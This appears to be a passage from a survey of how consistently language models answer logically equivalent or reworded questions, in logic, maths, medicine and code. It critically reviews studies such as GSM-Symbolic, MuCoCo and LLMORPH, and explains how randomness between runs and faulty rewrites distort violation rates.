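Faulty formulas are common in at least one of the three datasets. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic examined FOLIO's validation set and found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of its 275 entries. About a quarter of these had syntax errors, such as unmatched brackets. The rest were well formed but misstated the English, for example by leaving out information. The reviewers also judged the English in 17.8% of the entries to be ambiguous, so that more than one formula could reasonably express it.

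Zhou and colleagues removed FOLIO questions whose formulas a program could not parse, but that check does not catch a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Symbol rewrites are probably the most vulnerable to such errors. In the showcase, the new English for every premise came from a formula, while the formula rewrite in the researchers' worked example replaced only one premise. Bad formulas may therefore explain part of the high violation rate for symbol rewrites.

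It does not follow that 42.5% of the violations are false, because many errors in a formula don't affect the answer, FOLIO supplied only 16% of the original questions, and the validation portion may not be typical of the rest. LGMT may still produce far fewer false alarms than direct rewording, where Cho and colleagues found that only about 60% of violations were real faults. LGMT's actual rate of false alarms is probably above 1.4%, but these audits cannot show by how much.

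Some of the labels are wrong too. *FOLIO* (2022) reports using an inference engine to check that each label agreed with the formulas. Yet *LINC* (2023) identified errors in 22 of 204 validation questions, including eight whose labels contradicted their formulas. Brunello and colleagues later corrected 17 labels, or 8.4%. Wrong labels do not affect the violation rate, but they affect the four groups. A model that correctly answers both versions of a mislabelled question appears to have given the same wrong answer twice.

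### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the models allowed it, but they did not ask identical questions twice, so their violation rates include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation.

Reordering the premises, the closest thing to a rerun in the data, changed 20% of GPT-5.2's answers and 8.5% of Claude's. Answers probably vary no more than this between identical runs, since the new order might itself affect a model. Symbol rewrites changed about 32% of answers for both models, so the rewrites themselves probably account for at least 12 percentage points of the change for GPT-5.2 and 23 for Claude.

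In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems, rewrote their rules using a mixture of logical equivalences, and tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than when the researchers reran the original questions. Listing the equivalence rules in the prompt hardly helped. Accuracy on the rewrites rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

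Most of the changes in that experiment were therefore not random, but some of the rewrites are hard to read correctly. One original rule is that if Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. The rewrite begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history", then gives her contribution as the alternative. The researchers intended "not" to cover both the collecting and the appreciating, but a reader could apply it only to the collecting. The problem also states that Aurora doesn't collect videodisks, so on that reading the rule would already be true, and it would imply nothing about her contribution and no longer support the original answer.

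### Are the rewrites simply harder?

Logically equivalent questions can differ in difficulty. In the Wason selection task, a standard psychology experiment, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

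Psychologists call such differences content effects. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier research even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on an abstract version of the task. In the paper's own experiments, several language models of the time also did better with realistic rules. The card results don't show that mathematicians cannot reason logically, and a model that fails after a symbol rewrite may likewise have reasoned soundly about the original.

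But familiar content can also hide bad reasoning. People often accept the following argument because its conclusion is plausible: all students read, some people who read write essays, therefore some students write essays. They are much more likely to see that it is invalid if "are professors" replaces "write essays", although the form is the same. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews evidence that language models make similar mistakes with several types of inference. Replacing the content with symbols removes the plausible conclusion, so it can expose correct answers that depended on plausibility. To tell whether a model fails for this reason or because symbols are harder to reason about, an evaluator would need to vary plausibility separately from abstractness.

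Abstract symbols don't necessarily make problems harder for newer models, at least when the problems are short. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 judged 256 syllogisms, arguments with two premises, in each of several wordings. It was right on 99.6% with ordinary words and on all of them with long random symbols. But *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave wrong explanations for 25 of its correct decisions with random symbols, which the perfect score hides. With ordinary words, it did so for 16.

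Conclusion rewrites raise a different difficulty because, in conversation, someone who adds an alternative with "or" usually means it as a real possibility, and "five times five equals one" cannot be true. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues more generally that logically sound conclusions differ systematically from the inferences people make and accept. A model trained on human writing may treat the odd clause as purposeful.

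The added clause can even change the answer if the model uses only the premises, which contain no arithmetic and so don't establish that five times five is not one. If the premises refute the original conclusion, they refute "the original conclusion or five times five equals one" only when the model may also use its knowledge of arithmetic. Without that knowledge, the answer changes from False to Unknown. Likewise, adding a true arithmetic statement with "and" changes a True answer to Unknown. Most people would allow the arithmetic, but an evaluator could avoid the issue by stating in the prompt that it is allowed.

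Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty is not the main cause of the changes they found. When they compared two sets of complex rewrites, 19.2% of Qwen's answers differed between the sets, compared with 2.6% when they reran the original questions. The changes also went in both directions for o3, with 12.5% of answers going from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. If one set were simply harder, most changes should go from right to wrong.

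This is good evidence that the two sets were about equally hard, but both may have been hard enough to make the answers unstable. A model that is unsure about every complex rewrite would gain and lose correct answers in nearly equal numbers. The 2.6% doesn't rule this out, because it comes from the easier original questions. Rerunning the rewrites as well would show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

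### Does instability show pattern matching?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models approximate logical reasoning through pattern matching, and they treat correct answers that change after a rewrite as largely coincidental. Their results do show that the answers depend on wording.

The results are much weaker evidence of how the model reached its original answer. It might have guessed, but it might also have reasoned correctly and then misread the more awkward version. Its second argument could then be valid but answer the wrong question, like the Lean proof of a mistranslated pen problem. The share of GPT-5.2's pairs in which a correct answer changed, 16.50%, is therefore not an estimate of how often the model was right by coincidence.

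A model that relied entirely on meaningful names would have to guess once they were gone. With three labels, random guesses would match its earlier answers about a third of the time, or somewhat more if it favoured one label. GPT-5.2's answers matched in 68% of the symbol pairs, so much of what it needed evidently did not depend on the names. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues, who traced the internal circuits of language models and found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world.

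An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that models struggle with rewrites partly because they have to extract the logical structure from the wording. The researchers gave a small Llama model an extra input that encodes this structure and is the same for every equivalent version of a question. With one training method, the share of changed answers fell from 37.1% to 16.6%, but accuracy on the rewrites rose only from 62.7% to 66.8%. The shared input should make the model's answers more consistent, but it does not ensure that they are right.

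The models in these two studies are at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026, so their violation rates may be out of date. Inferring a model's method from its changed answers is difficult for newer models too.

### Tests with "and", "or" and "not"

Every relation in LGMT requires the answer to stay the same, so a model that always answered Unknown would have a violation rate of zero. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, used relations that include a required change. They asked models whether statements of fact were true, both singly and in combination. If a(p) is the model's answer to statement p, consistency requires

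a(not p) = not a(p),

a(p and q) = a(p) and a(q),

a(p or q) = a(p) or a(q).

Under the last rule, a model that accepts "Lima is in Peru" but rejects "Cairo is in Spain" must still accept "Lima is in Peru or Cairo is in Spain".

Ghosh and colleagues also tested De Morgan's laws, one of which is that "not (p or q)" means the same as "not p and not q". On these pairs, the now obsolete Llama 2 13B called every statement true, so its consistency was 1.00 although its accuracy was 0.25. A model that calls every statement true would also satisfy the rules for "and" and "or", since two true statements make a true combination. But it would fail every negation test because it would accept both a statement and its opposite.

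The researchers made their negations by swapping the object of a fact instead of adding the word "not", so "Lima is in Peru" might become "Lima is in Chile". This keeps the English simple, but the two statements have opposite truth values only if one of them is true. "Lima is in Japan" and "Lima is in Chile" are both false, so a model that rejects both is correct. The test therefore requires known facts, which amount to an answer key, and it doesn't show whether a model understands "not".

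LGMT could test whether a model changes its answer when it should, without needing an answer key, by negating the conclusion. A True answer would have to become False, a False answer would have to become True, and an Unknown answer would have to stay the same. This would catch a model that always answered True, but not one that always answered Unknown.

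## Do scores hold up in mathematics, medicine and code?

Because few people ask a language model whether property P implies property Q, researchers have also altered questions in mathematics, economics, medicine and programming to see whether models still answer them correctly. Scores usually fell, but how to interpret a drop depends on what the researchers changed.

### Rewording, distraction and new problems

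A test problem might be to find the cost of six pens sold in packs of three at £2 a pack. An evaluator could reword it, add an irrelevant detail (two of the pens are blue), or change the number of pens to nine.

Rewording the question or adding irrelevant details leaves the correct answer at £4, so both are invariance tests and need no answer key. Asking about nine pens changes the correct answer to £6, so that test needs a new key or a rule that links the two answers.

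A new problem may also be harder than the original. Changing six pens to nine barely affects the difficulty, but changing six to 5,874 means the model must do long division as well as find the right method. A model that gets the harder version wrong may have understood the problem but made an arithmetic error. New problems still give better protection against memorised answers.

### New numbers in mathematics

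Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made all three kinds of change in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Changing the names in a problem, the mildest rewording, affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. When both were changed, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of questions. A model that solved either every version of a problem or none would have scored the same on every set. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B lost almost nothing on average, while Gemma 2 9B and several other small models lost more. Adding one clause that looked relevant but wasn't lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning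 steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The evidence from new numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, and if one question is hard, the other 49 from its template probably are too. When the researchers accounted for differences in difficulty between templates, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

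They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. After adjusting for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the prompt's worked examples in four other styles, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change with any of those styles.

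A change that isn't significant may still be real, because a comparison with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. But the retest undermines the claim that changing the numbers in questions reveals a general inability to reason. The researchers did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, so the retest doesn't affect that result.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) deliberately varies difficulty. The original solution method still works after its simple changes but fails after its hard ones. In the pen problem, a hard change would be to add packs of five at £3 and ask for the cheapest way to buy at least eleven pens. Dividing by the pack size no longer works, and neither does always choosing the better-value pack. The cheapest purchase is one pack of five and two packs of three, for £7.

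A model that solves the simple version but not the hard one may have learned a method without learning when it applies. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the hard changes also make the solution more complex, so the model may fail just because the new problem is too difficult.

### A red herring in an economics exam

Irrelevant material still causes problems for much newer models. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) collected 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that did not change the correct answer. Each of 38 models answered both versions five times with a request for an explanation and five times without.

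The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, and rose by 0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The average net loss implies a hidden defect rate of at least 12% for this change.

Two of the checks that take less effort would have missed most of these errors. Models repeated their answers across the five runs about as reliably with the passage as without it. When asked to explain, they gave reasoning that supported their answer 84.6% of the time with the passage and 85.9% without. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not noticeably reduce the damage.

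Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability does not protect models from a drop in score. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points, those that can but did not in this test lost 12.8, and those with no such mode lost 13.9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

However, the groups' accuracy on the clean problems differed, at 66.5%, 54.9% and 44.3%, so the passage reduced their correct answers by about 17%, 23% and 31% respectively. By this measure, the more accurate groups lost proportionally less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the last group has five models and the groups differ in more than reasoning. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model overall at 79%, was also among the least affected.

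The models lost most on problems they had rated as easy, 17.6 points on the easiest quarter and 6.1 on the hardest. Part of this difference arises because 42% of the combinations of model and problem in the hardest quarter had no correct answers to lose. The paper's title is stronger than its data support. The models rated the problems with red herrings as only 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

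The result depends on the added passages being irrelevant. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data, so other researchers have to request them to check this.

### New instructions and reordered options

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) kept the questions the same and changed the instructions around them. They tested nine open models from 2024, ranging from Qwen2 7B to Llama 3.1 405B, with ten different prompts. In their headline results, paraphrasing the prompt changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by up to 10%, although the detailed results include a swing of 15.2%. Reordering the answer options on another benchmark, AGIEval, changed accuracy by up to 6.1% in the headline results, but by up to 7.5% for most models and 29.2% for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model in the detailed results.

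These swings overstate the effect of a minor change in wording or option order. Some of the ten prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, so they were not all paraphrases of one another. In the option test, the researchers put every correct answer at A in one round, at B in the next, and so on. A model that tends to choose C when it is unsure will score well in the round where C is always correct and badly in the others. An ordinary shuffle would spread the correct answers over all the letters and hide most of that preference.

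Even so, the measured gap between two models can change greatly with the order of the answer options. At the extremes, Llama 3.1 405B led Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro by one point (70.5% to 69.5%) or by twelve (75% to 63%).

Nalbandyan and colleagues also measured how consistent a model's answers were, whether or not they were correct. For each question, they compared every pair of the model's answers and calculated the share that matched. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If eight are A and two are B, 28 pairs match on A and one on B, so the consistency rate is 29/45, or 64%.

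More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the older Llama 3 70B, yet their consistency rates across prompts were almost the same (70.8% and 72%). When the researchers repeated questions with only the random seed changed, Qwen2 7B, the smallest model, was the most consistent on both multiple-choice benchmarks despite its low accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, was the only one whose accuracy stayed within a range of five points on every benchmark.

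### When no option is right

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". They began with 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.7% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for reasoning, lost the least. The figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points is a net loss of six questions, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

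Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that really reasons should not lose accuracy. But the alteration changes the task, even though the patient is the same. On the original question, a doctor who is unsure can pick the best option. On the altered one, she has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, including those that would be reasonable second choices. The study did not test doctors, so it can't show how much harder the altered version is for someone who does reason.

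The scores also depend on how readily a model chooses "None of the other answers", a habit that has little to do with medicine. That option was correct on every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% and a model that never did would have scored zero. Including questions where it was wrong would have separated this habit from medical knowledge.

### Checking a medical judgement against its own rules

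In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a relation that avoids these difficulties. The paper deals with risk of bias, the danger that flaws in a clinical trial have distorted its result. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has a standard method for judging this risk. Assessors answer 22 detailed questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each of five areas. The overall rating is generally the worst of the five.

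The researchers had ten models answer the detailed questions and also rate each area directly. They then applied Cochrane's rules to each model's answers and compared the resulting rating with the model's direct one. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct rating. The two ratings agreed 87.6% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% for the open model DeepSeek V3.2, about 79% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 51.4% for the much smaller Qwen3 32B.

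Cochrane's rules only propose a rating, so a model's direct rating can differ from it without being wrong. But the experts' ratings suggest that the direct rating is usually the less accurate of the two. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rating derived from the rules matched the experts 66.6% of the time, and the direct rating matched them 46.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 70.8% and 67.9%. A user could therefore improve the ratings by asking the model only the detailed questions and using a simple program to apply the rules to its answers.

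Huang and colleagues put more weight on another figure. Gemini's assessment was consistent from the first question to the overall rating in only 45.1% of cases, and no other model did better. They call this a catastrophic compounding of errors. Most of it is ordinary multiplication. Gemini's direct and derived ratings agreed 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1% of the time in the five areas. If disagreements in different areas were independent, all five would agree in

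0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 ≈ 0.47

of the assessments. The actual figure was 46.8%, so there is no sign that a disagreement in one area makes others more likely. The main trouble is the area with 58.5%, which concerns departures from the intended treatment and has some of the most complicated rules.

On a separate set of trials, the researchers asked models to quote the evidence for their ratings, to check whether correct ratings were coincidental. They report that up to 48% of all ratings were "blind guesses", meaning correct ratings whose quotation overlapped too little with the one experts had chosen. This figure depends heavily on the overlap required. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 3.1% with a threshold of 0.1 and 46.5% with one of 0.9. A model that quotes a different but equally good sentence would count as guessing under the strict threshold.

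### Renamed variables and rewritten loops

Code is well suited to invariance tests, because one can rewrite a program without changing what it does and then run it to check. *MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) used eleven such rewrites. Some rename variables, some turn one kind of loop into another, and some change the logic without affecting the result, such as replacing 5 with 4 + 1. The tasks included writing code, predicting a program's output and working out which input would produce a given output.

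Of 147,935 pairs of original and rewritten tasks, 14.82% exposed an inconsistency. The rate was 2.9% for GPT-5 and between 12.7% and 21.2% for the other six models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1. Renaming exposed inconsistencies most often, at 16.3%, compared with 11.6% for changes of syntax. In one case, the researchers replaced only the names of a function and its variables with random letters, and several models changed their prediction of its output. Names don't affect what a program does, but they evidently help models interpret it, just as meaningful names helped with the logic problems.

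About 55% of the inconsistencies Chua and colleagues counted paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. These mixed pairs made up roughly 8% of all pairs. In the other inconsistencies, one output was unusable (for example, code that would not run) or both answers were wrong in different ways.

They also compared MuCoCo with Turbulence, a benchmark that changes the numbers in a programming task so that each version has a different answer. MuCoCo's overall inconsistency rate was higher, 41.4% against 33.8%, because a larger share of its pairs asked models to predict outputs, where they contradict themselves most. On predicting outputs, both methods had a rate of 73.8%. On predicting inputs, the rates were 19.3% for MuCoCo and 19.8% for Turbulence, and on writing code they were 5.8% and 7.5%. Rewriting a program and changing its numbers thus exposed inconsistencies at similar rates, though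 not necessarily the same ones.

### Are stronger models steadier?

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, report that larger models can be less stable than smaller ones. They gave seven open models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each, including the unchanged original, a paraphrase, a version with the facts in another order and a version set in a business. An answer counted as stable if its score changed by less than 0.05. The steadiest model was the small Qwen3-30B, at 79.6%, ahead of the larger Qwen3-235B at 69.7%.

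In the other two families, the larger model had the higher stability rate, at 67.1% for Hermes 405B versus 50.7% for Hermes 70B, and 64.5% for gpt-oss-120b versus 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b. However, the average size of the change in score, another of the paper's measures, was smaller for Hermes 70B than for Hermes 405B. The results therefore support the claim that size doesn't predict stability, which agrees with SCORE, but not the stronger claim that smaller models are generally steadier.

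Even the weaker claim rests on an unreliable measure. The score is the similarity between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the model's solution and a reference solution. Two solutions to the pen problem that differ only in ending with £4 or £6 would have very similar embeddings, although one is wrong. Two correct solutions with different explanations could be less similar. The researchers also ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, and cut off replies at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), which a model that reasons at length might reach before giving its answer.

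One of the eight versions of each problem adds a contrasting scenario or a common misconception, which de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge can change the meaning. This was the only change that lowered every model's average score, and they present it as a universal weakness. But if the meaning of a question changes, a different answer is not a failure of invariance. The published stability rates also seem to include this version, since they match whole numbers of answers out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight versions.

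Accuracy is a better guide to stability than model size, partly because the violation rate on a valid invariance test can't exceed twice the average error rate. A model that is almost always right can therefore rarely contradict itself. Dividing a strong model's violation rate by its error rate shows whether it is steadier than its accuracy alone would suggest. The last column of this table gives that ratio for MuCoCo.

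| Model | Accuracy | Violation rate | Violations per 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 2.9% | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71.9% | 12.7% | 45 |
| Codestral | 69.1% | 14.5% | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 18.2% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.8% | 16.5% | 50 |
| Gemma 3 | 63.6% | 17.7% | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 42 |

GPT-5 contradicted itself least often, even at its minimum reasoning setting, but it had the most contradictions per wrong answer. Its mistakes depended more on the version of the task. Llama 3.1 failed many tasks in both versions, and a model that fails both versions in the same way counts as consistent.

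If this pattern holds for other strong models, consistency tests will find fewer faults as models improve but will expose a larger share of those that remain. GPT-5 is only one model, though, and the ratio mixes several kinds of inconsistency. The economics exam, given to newer models, shows that high accuracy on clean problems doesn't guarantee stability under every change. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

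## When is a changed answer the test's fault?

A changed answer is evidence of a fault in the model only if the test was sound. The rewrite may have changed the question's meaning, so that a different answer was correct. The comparison may have counted two phrasings of the same answer as different answers. Or the model may vary so much from run to run that its answer would have changed even without the rewrite.

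### The LLMORPH experiment

Cho and colleagues, who collected the 191 relations for language tasks, also built LLMORPH, a tool that applies 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. They ran 561,267 tests, each with an original input and at least one altered version.

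The models violated the relation in 18% of the tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%), but the rate varied far more by relation than by model. Some relations only forbid the model to call certain pairs of sentences contradictory, and the models almost never violated those. Another requires a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, to reverse when the two names swap places, and the models violated it 80% of the time. The average therefore depends heavily on which relations the evaluator includes.

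The datasets have reference answers for the original inputs, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of test. The shares below are rounded.

| | Relation satisfied | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

Grading against the key found more faults, but it would have passed the 11% of cases in the top right. In the 27% at the bottom left, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered version. The models violated the relation in about 27% of the tests where the original answer was wrong (10 out of 37) and 17% of those where it was right (11 out of 64). A violation is therefore only a weak sign that the original answer is wrong.

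Some of the answers in the bottom row were probably not wrong. On the relation-naming task, 57% of tests fell in the bottom left cell, compared with 13% to 23% on the other tasks. That task often has several correct answers, but the answer key lists only one. David Bowie, for example, is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

Three of the researchers examined 967 violations by hand (the paper's introduction gives the number as 937) and judged 62% to be real faults. They had drawn three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that the models rarely broke counted as much as one they broke often. The 62% may therefore differ from the share of all violations that were real. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a shorter paper about the tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

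The researchers consider their false-alarm rate comparable to those in earlier tests of language software. That is a little generous, because only four of the 15 earlier studies they list had a worst result of 38% or more.

### Rewrites that change the question

Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. One relation introduces a spelling mistake that should not affect the answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which even a careful reader might not be able to answer. Other rewrites changed too little to justify the different answer that the relation required.

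A change in meaning is often harder to spot than a mangled word. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses pairs of survey questions that were meant to be paraphrases. Its developers excluded 19 of the 108 pairs because the scope or strength had changed, for instance where "everyone" had replaced "citizens" or "necessary" had replaced "should". Someone can consistently believe that a government should do something without believing it is necessary. The developers chose which pairs to exclude before they had any model results. This matters because a researcher who has seen the answers can find a reason to excuse almost any pair. They also scored all 108 pairs as a check.

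Whether two questions are equivalent also depends on the task. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on AI brand recommendations, gives the example of adding "available in France" to a request. This may rightly change the list of recommended products, so a test that required the same list would reward a model for ignoring the added condition.

Evaluators can filter paraphrases automatically. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had one model write paraphrases and discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other models then judged whether the meaning was the same. A fourth model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, had to find that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with this procedure on 97% to 98% of them.

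If 3% of rewrites change the question's meaning, they can add at most three percentage points to a violation rate measured against the original questions. At least 14 points of a 17% violation rate would then be real inconsistency, but a 4% rate might come mostly from the changes in meaning.

Drift can also distort a comparison between two kinds of rewrite. Zhang and Guo (2026) found in *AgentDiff* that paraphrases and synonyms changed models' answers about 20 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or irrelevant sentences did. They conclude that models are more sensitive to the words that carry meaning. But a small language model wrote the paraphrases and another small model checked them, while fixed rules produced the other changes. The paraphrases had more chances to drift, which may explain part of the gap, although Zhang and Guo also tried other judges and rewriting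 models.

### Comparisons that misread the answers

Comparing answers is easy when the model must choose from a few labels, and Cho and colleagues found no comparison errors on the task with three labels. For free text, LLMORPH measures the similarity between the two answers' embeddings. It treats the answers as equivalent if the similarity is at least 0.8, and as different if it is at most 0.4.

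This worked poorly on short answers. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program treated "unknown" and an equivalent reply as different. In the relation-naming task, 24% arose because both answers were correct. For example, when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model might reply "son" one time and "successor" the next.

Whether a changed answer is a fault can depend on the prompt's instructions. In one test, a passage stated that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and GPT-4o was asked what features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but after LLMORPH inserted some extra spaces it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues count this as a real fault. Geographers would accept the second answer, since glaciers carve cirques, but the prompt told the model to use only the passage, which doesn't say that they do.

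Rigid scoring can create a much larger apparent sensitivity to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with twelve different sets of instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they scored Google's Gemma 2 by which option it assigned the highest probability. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote out a reply and a second model compared it with the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On MATH, where the scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

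Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may come more from the scoring than from a flaw in the models. Their evidence supports this for average scores but is weaker for individual questions. When people graded a sample of the answers, they gave all twelve answers to a question the same verdict for only 73% of questions, and for 52% on the hardest benchmark. More than a quarter of the questions therefore had both right and wrong answers, which average scores don't show.

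Contradictory answers can also have very similar embeddings, in which case the test misses the contradiction. These errors lower the violation rate, and nobody will find them by examining only the violations the test flags.

### The arithmetic of randomness

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and that its attempts are independent. If an evaluator asks the question twice, the model may be right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. The probability that its two scores differ is

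2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

A rewording that had no effect at all would therefore appear to change the result in 18% of pairs.

Now let the probability of a correct answer be p for the original and q for the rewording. The scores differ if exactly one answer is correct, which has probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the rewording with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average leaves the part of the disagreement that comes from the change of wording:

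(p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

The table shows the result when the rewording lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Questions asked | Both answers right | Right, then wrong | Scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original twice | 81% | 9% | 18% |
| Rewording twice | 64% | 16% | 32% |
| Original, then rewording | 72% | 18% | 26% |

The two wordings disagree in 26% of pairs, and repeats of the same wording disagree in 25% on average, so the rewording adds only one point of disagreement. That excess is the square of the difference in accuracy, (0.9 − 0.8)², and squaring makes it look tiny although the rewording doubles the number of wrong answers from 10% to 20%. This is a good reason to report the change in accuracy as well.

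The baseline must include both wordings. An evaluator who repeated only the original would compare 26% with 18% and attribute the eight-point difference to a direct effect of the wording, when most of it reflects greater randomness on the reworded question. The hidden defect rate also needs a baseline, because asking the original question twice gives a right answer and then a wrong one in 9% of pairs.

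None of this requires an answer key. If pₐ and qₐ are the probabilities that the model gives answer a to the two wordings, the excess disagreement between the answers themselves is ½ Σ(pₐ − qₐ)², summed over all possible answers. With two possible answers, this reduces to (p − q)².

### How much do answers vary in practice?

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53% of the questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 98%. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures fell to 11% and 94%. A violation rate that would be alarming for one model could therefore be ordinary noise for another.

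In open-ended work, random variation between runs can exceed the effect under study. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt explained 4% of the variation in one measure, fluency, while repeated sampling from the same model and prompt explained 34%. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports an extreme case from the transcription of oral-history recordings. In the main run, a Gemini model given no background information had a word error rate of 283% on one recording, which is possible because every invented word counts as an error. When the researchers repeated the transcription, the median was 41%. Anyone who compared only the main run with a run using a better prompt would have wrongly attributed a large, mostly random improvement to the prompt.

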